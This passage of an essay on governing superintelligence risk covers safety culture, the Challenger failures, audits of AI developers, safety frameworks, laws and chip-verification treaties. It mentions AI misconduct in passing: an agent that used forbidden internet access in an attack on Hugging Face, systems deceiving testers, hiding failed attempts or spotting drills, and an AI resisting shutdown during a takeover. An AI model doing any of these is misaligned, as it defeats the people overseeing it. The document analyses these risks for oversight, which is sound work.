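One safeguard reduces the risk to 1.1 per cent and a second reduces it to 0.3 per cent, but a third raises it to 0.31 per cent.

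The Berkeley group chose organisations already known for safety, so we can't learn from its studies how many others had the same habits and failed. Carrier crews had also learned from earlier disasters, including the 1967 fire on the *USS Forrestal*, which killed 134 people. Nobody could learn from an irreversible catastrophe in that way. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground when something goes wrong, so their work is less tightly coupled than running a reactor.

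Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an accident that hasn't happened yet may still happen. It also gives no yearly accident rate, which people need when they decide whether a technology is worth the risk. Kroll and colleagues add that many famous disasters were less surprising than his theory might suggest. Before accidents such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, people knew about the hazards and did not act on them.

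Together, the theories suggest that good habits can greatly lower the yearly risk, but that complexity and speed limit how far it can fall. A superintelligence would be both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, since nobody could fully follow its internal workings and it could act much faster than the staff running it. Operators could loosen the coupling by adding delays, step limits and human approvals, but they would lose much of the system's speed.

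Neither theory covers a system that might hide its faults from the people testing it, a problem that Navaie says high-reliability industries mostly don't have. The habits of a carrier crew would therefore help with ordinary faults and human mistakes, but would protect much less against a superintelligence that was trying to deceive its operators.

### How warnings become normal

An organisation with good habits can lose them without noticing. One way this happens is through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. Her example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

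Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the space shuttle's two booster rockets. The design was supposed to keep hot gas away from them, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas reached a seal and wore part of it away. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin. Over the next four years, more flights came back with damaged seals, and the damage was sometimes worse than before. Each safe return made the damage seem more familiar and more acceptable.

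The evening before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was unusually cold and cold rubber might not seal the joints in time. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers had struggled to prove that temperature mattered because some warm-weather launches had also damaged the seals.

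The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights, including the undamaged ones. The seals were damaged on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. NASA had these figures on the night of the decision. At the commission's televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of the rubber in ice water and showed that it lost its springiness.

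Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Each decision to accept the damage looked reasonable given the one before it, so telling people to follow the rules more strictly would not have solved the problem. The 24 safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. By the same calculation used for AI tests, 24 trials without a disaster show only that the failure rate is probably below about 12 per cent.

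NASA then made a similar mistake. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. In total, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

AI developers face the same temptation whenever an agent breaks a rule in a test and does no lasting harm. OpenAI staff, for instance, saw an agent with forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One defence is to write down in advance which results would stop the work, and to compare each new result with that original limit instead of the last accepted result. This protects against gradual drift, but someone can still change the limit.

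### Hazards in AI development

Kroll and colleagues compared past disasters with current AI development and identified six hazards that they think the field has not learned to avoid. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, discourage people from reporting bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto users and operators.

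People who are always rushed make up for delays by cutting safety margins. Before the Chernobyl accident, operators postponed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories would have enough power to meet their end-of-quarter targets. The late shift then didn't recognise how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. The GAO report describes a milder case, the refurbishment of the United States' B61 bombs, where the agency's "success-oriented" schedule left no time for failed tests. Some tests failed and reviewers recommended more testing, but the agency went ahead with full production. Kroll and colleagues see similar pressure in AI, where companies talk of a race and offer unfinished products that others come to depend on.

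Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organisation that didn't want bad news. Its risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's investments. The department then changed its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed.

Symbolic compliance means doing the visible parts of safety work without reducing the risk. For example, a team might complete a detailed risk report after its managers have decided to launch. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and they question the use of a security test if leaders routinely release products that fail it. Safety work is more than symbolic when a bad result changes a decision. By that standard, OpenAI's safety testing was more than symbolic when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although one cancelled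 launch doesn't prove that it would do the same under greater pressure.

The six hazards come from case studies of disasters, which don't show how often rushed or secretive organisations avoid disaster. Kroll and colleagues also don't measure how common the hazards are in AI companies. Their work gives a company good reasons to look for these problems, but no way to estimate its yearly risk.

They also reject questions about the dangers of hypothetical inventions, especially when those questions distract from the risks of real systems. They think people who fear an AI apocalypse ignore what safety science has already learned and overestimate how exceptional AI is. They have a point, because a company that ignores warnings about today's agents is unlikely to handle a superintelligence well.

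But this doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe, or that nobody will build one. It also fits badly with their own advice. They recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and suggests reasons why. They also want critics to think through the worst cases during development. A company planning to build a superintelligence can't do either without asking what a superintelligence might do.

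### Human skill when AI does the work

Even a careful organisation could lose the ability to supervise its AI systems if its staff stop doing the work themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) mentions an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months. Most programmers probably rely on AI far less. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of a sample of American Python code.

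AI has also begun to take over research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to judge who led the research.

According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026), a typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says the line count almost certainly overstates the real gain. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Someone who used to add 100 lines a day would now have 800 to check, which would take four hours at a careful pace of 200 lines an hour.

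None of these figures measures whether the engineers have lost any skill. Programs called compilers took over the job of writing machine instructions decades ago. Very few programmers need that skill today, because a compiler does a narrow job that people can specify exactly, and it almost never needs a person to take over. An AI agent that designs software, however, makes the kind of decisions that its reviewers are supposed to judge.

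Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards when they worked without it. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Spotting growths is also a visual skill, which may fade faster than an engineer's understanding of software.

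People also make poor backups for machines that usually work. Kroll and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation removes the routine work that maintains people's skills but still leaves them to handle emergencies. People also stop paying close attention. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed her, and video from the car showed that the safety driver was not ready to take over.

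Lack of skill can weaken oversight even when the overseer is paying attention. In the B61 programme, the Air Force officer who was supposed to check the agency's work didn't raise serious concerns about its tests, and Air Force officials told GAO that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise needed.

Nobody could match a superintelligence at most of its work, so its operators would have to choose which skills to keep. They would need to be able to notice when something was wrong, stop the system, and run essential services without it, even if less well.

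### Routines for the operators

Drills are one way to keep these skills. Operators can rehearse a shutdown, or secretly plant a fault and measure how long staff take to find it. Kroll and colleagues mention that some internet companies deliberately break parts of their running services to practise recovery, a method called chaos engineering. OpenAI took ten days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a drill might have revealed that weakness earlier. But drills work less well if staff know when to expect them. A superintelligence might also recognise a drill and behave differently.

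Reports of near misses can reveal a rising risk before a disaster happens. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail together, and each fails 1 time in 100. All three fail together once in a million uses, but exactly two fail about once in 3,400 uses. An operator that records every double failure would get about 300 warnings for each catastrophe. It gets those warnings only if people report what they see. Aviation and medicine have systems that protect staff who report hazards, and Kroll and colleagues think AI companies need similar protection. Even with full reporting, the count could be misleadingly low if a superintelligence concealed its failed attempts.

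Somebody also has to be able to stop the work. On a carrier any sailor could do so, but Kroll and colleagues warn that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive. They give Google's "error budget" as an example. A service that is supposed to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can override the rule, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. For a superintelligence, the budget would have to count near misses, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

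The people with this authority should include some who really doubt the system is safe. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the criticism was only an exercise. A real critic needs access to the evidence and protection from dismissal.

Finally, staff have to practise working without the system. If a superintelligence ran the national power grid, engineers could take over for one day in every 20, though the grid would probably run less efficiently on those days. That is a lot to give up for a company under competitive pressure, and managers would be tempted to skip the practice after a few good years. But if nobody could run the grid without the system any more, stopping it would cause a national blackout, so an engineer who saw a warning sign would probably let it run.

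## Rules and checks from outside the developer

An outside authority could require the safety drills that managers are tempted to skip after a few good years. It could also inspect a developer's work or order the developer to stop. But AI companies themselves wrote many of the rules they follow on catastrophic risk, and they can change them.

### A promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published an early one in 2023 that included a promise to pause training. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

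Anthropic worried that if one developer paused alone, rivals would move ahead, and argued that the developer could no longer do safety research on leading models. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed limit, the danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. NASA's managers similarly came to accept damaged seals over time.

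The narrower promise is weakest in a close race. If two companies adopt it and are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however great the risk. In the racing model described earlier, nearly level teams also cut safety the most. A law that bound both companies would avoid this problem, because neither would fall behind the other by obeying it.

Anthropic paused some of its work that summer anyway, but outsiders can no longer point to a written rule that says when it must.

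### What safety frameworks commit developers to

In December 2025, Anthropic's framework was already the most detailed of the 12 that Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

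| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Choosing safeguards | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |

A good framework, in their view, states how much risk the company will accept and turns this into rules that outsiders can check. For example, a company might promise that once an agent can work alone for a week, its monitors must catch 99 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, or development stops. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. This is a serious gap, because safe use requires a stated limit on the chance of catastrophe. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like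 a pause, and their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described future research.

Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment appeared in writing, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so these scores don't measure how safe the companies are. They also based their criteria on a proposal that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped develop. A company with a vague framework could still be careful, but outsiders would struggle to tell when it had broken a commitment.

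### How an audit works

An audit lets outsiders check a company's claims against evidence that the public can't see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. At the second level, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

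Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its agents do. At the lower levels, an auditor might read the monitoring policy, then interview staff and inspect the logs. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the logs and that no agents were running on computers the logs didn't cover.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, training process and computing budget, as well as to staff and management records. METR's access to Anthropic comes fairly close. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Not seeing the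 design could matter a great deal, because some designs, such as that of OpenAI's Astra, let a model reason without writing everything down.

Payment is another difficulty, because auditors who depend on a company's money have a reason to please it. METR states in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

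Even an unpaid auditor may hold back criticism if the company can choose a different one next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they may benefit if companies adopt its advice, but that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

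Auditors also have to repeat their audits often. A developer that releases a model every three weeks would release about 17 between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. They would combine automated monitoring, regular deep reviews, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model. That schedule suits the risk better than audits tied to releases, because agents can do damage inside a company before their release.

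Current practice is weakest after an outside reviewer finds a problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. METR could publish this criticism, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its plans.

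METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Aviation regulators have much more power than these evaluators. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and airlines couldn't fly passengers in it again until the regulators were satisfied.

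### Have the companies kept their promises on evaluators?

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which goes further than occasional audits (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same.

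Anthropic has kept much of its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Under the terms CNA describes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined confidential details, and METR can publicly object. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

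METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because publishing it might speed up the race. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it, and METR says much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

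OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four good choices. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.

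OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't provide employee-level access. He seems right, because a four-month project on a chosen subject is not ongoing access to the company. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the promise.

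Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI auditors have few established rules to apply, unlike accountants checking a company's books. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can work out better standards.

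An honest company would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe, because the system might deceive both the developer and the auditor. Even the highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose rules out only deception by the developer. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. Auditors can reliably check whether a company locked its server room, but judging what a superintelligence would do outside that room is as hard for them as for anyone else.

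### Whether anyone can order a developer to stop

An audit protects the public more if someone has the power to act on a bad result. By early December 2026, European Union law provided the strongest such power among the main laws and agreements on advanced AI.

| Instrument | Status | Power to make a developer stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
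| California's SB 53 | In force | None, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None, but the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None |
| Paris call | Announced on 9 November 2026 | None |

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and carry out its own evaluation of the model. It can also request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

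This power has a large gap, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore keep a superintelligence out of European products while its developer went on training it in California. Some obligations apply earlier. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. But a framework is much weaker than a power to halt a training run, and a system that escaped from a laboratory could do harm in Europe without being on sale there.

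California's law covers internal use as well. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.003 per cent of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February. The fine would not deter a company that could earn an extra $50 million by launching a product before finishing the promised tests, even if the company were certain to be caught. The state came closer to requiring an emergency stop in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

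New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is useful even though the fines are small, because it makes it harder for a company to hide an accident.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for the California law that is separate from its main safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the regulator and another that they use. The explanation could be more innocent, since a legal document has to meet requirements that a company's own policy doesn't. But the law would still enforce only what the company put in the compliance document.

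In the White House accord, leading companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it, but argues that a single company abandoning such commitments could endanger the public. Tom's Guide mentions an investigation of the industry by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission can ask a court to halt unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer that lied about its safeguards might have to stop. This power would be harder to use against a developer that was honest about taking a terrible risk.

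In the Paris call, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The call gave governments no power to make the companies interrupt their models.

### Proposals for stronger limits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that voluntary promises aren't enough and proposes that American law impose five requirements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between progress in capabilities and progress in safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe. The assessments would cover training and internal use, which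 would address the gap in the EU's powers.

A speed limit on self-improvement might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which would allow at most 26. The wait would not limit how much capability could increase from one generation to the next. Its value depends on whether the company can use the time to find faults and whether anyone can extend the wait when tests go badly.

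Some of Amodei's critics want an outright ban. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025 instead calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed. Scientists might also struggle to reach one without a superintelligence to study, although they could agree on some precautions by studying weaker systems. Public support would be easier to measure. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. But people who think development is too fast don't necessarily want to prohibit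 superintelligence.

A national ban would not bind developers in other countries. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that would begin with the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those that use more than 10²². Countries would also register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023.

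The limit on chips is low so that someone with a small unregistered cluster could do modest research but could not train a prohibited model in a reasonable time. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly five years to reach the prohibited one. But the low limit would also require inspectors to keep track of equipment that many universities and small companies own.

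Christiano's third Hinton lecture was about ways to reduce the risk, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters more (Christiano and Wiblin). Patel explains that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of rapid improvements, and the American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

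Talks between the United States and China have made a much smaller start. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on the subject. The hotline could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### What inspectors could check

Neither country is likely to accept a limit unless it can check that the other is obeying. Chips are the easiest to check because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced ones, and large groups of them are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, so it needs large power connections and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and measure how much power the building uses.

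They could also check what the chips had been doing. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the network they are training. The developer would keep records of each run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and test whether their snapshots matched the records. If 1 per cent of the chips had taken part in a secret run and the snapshots recorded it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

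1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspectors could examine a sample of chips instead of every chip. This works only if they have a complete list of chips to sample from, the chips record accurate snapshots, and nobody can erase those snapshots. No government has yet used such a system to enforce an AI treaty.

Other kinds of cheating would be much harder to detect. Researchers could discover a more efficient algorithm using a small number of chips and keep it secret. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after four years a run at the legal limit would produce what would take 81 times as many calculations today. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and its inspectors would need to know about the discoveries that made this necessary.

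Trained models are also harder to count than missiles, because a model is a file and inspectors can't be sure that nobody has copied it to another building. Monitoring electricity wouldn't reliably distinguish training from ordinary use, because reinforcement learning, a form of training, also involves running a model many times to see how well it performs. Inspectors might need access to the software, which would risk exposing trade secrets and military work.

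The main limitation of these methods is that they can show how much computing power a country used, but not whether the resulting system is safe. They are therefore better suited to a ban on large training runs than to an agreement that allows a well-aligned superintelligence. If an existing system became able to improve itself on a few hidden chips, inspections of large data centres would come too late.

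### Arguments against restraint

An authority able to enforce a worldwide limit would have enormous power. If it let a few laboratories continue, whoever controlled them might gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. Governments could also exempt their own military projects and use the rules against their opponents. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that, during an AI takeover, a system resisting a government shutdown could confuse the public about whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing its powers. People would have more reason to blame the government if it had already abused its powers.

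This is a strong argument for dividing the authority among several bodies and letting courts review its decisions. It is a weaker argument for leaving companies alone, because a company that controlled a superintelligence with no outside check would hold even more dangerous power.

Delaying AI would also harm people it could have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies only to a pause by one country, and he wants Amodei to say directly whether a pause that included everyone would be good.

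The United States could gain some time without China's cooperation. Amodei wants to block exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and protect American models from theft, so that American companies have time to be more careful. But this would provide only as much time as the American lead allowed, and it might make China less willing to accept inspections.

The US government has so far refused to slow development. President Trump argues that strict rules could hold back American progress and let China catch up. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any bill. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in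 the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

Narrower measures might get those votes in Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks both parties would support better protection against the theft of AI models, and sees signs of broad support for protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, and fitting AI systems with emergency off switches. An off switch would add little to the promises made in Paris if only the company could use it. A regulator with the authority to order its use could stop a developer that wanted to continue.
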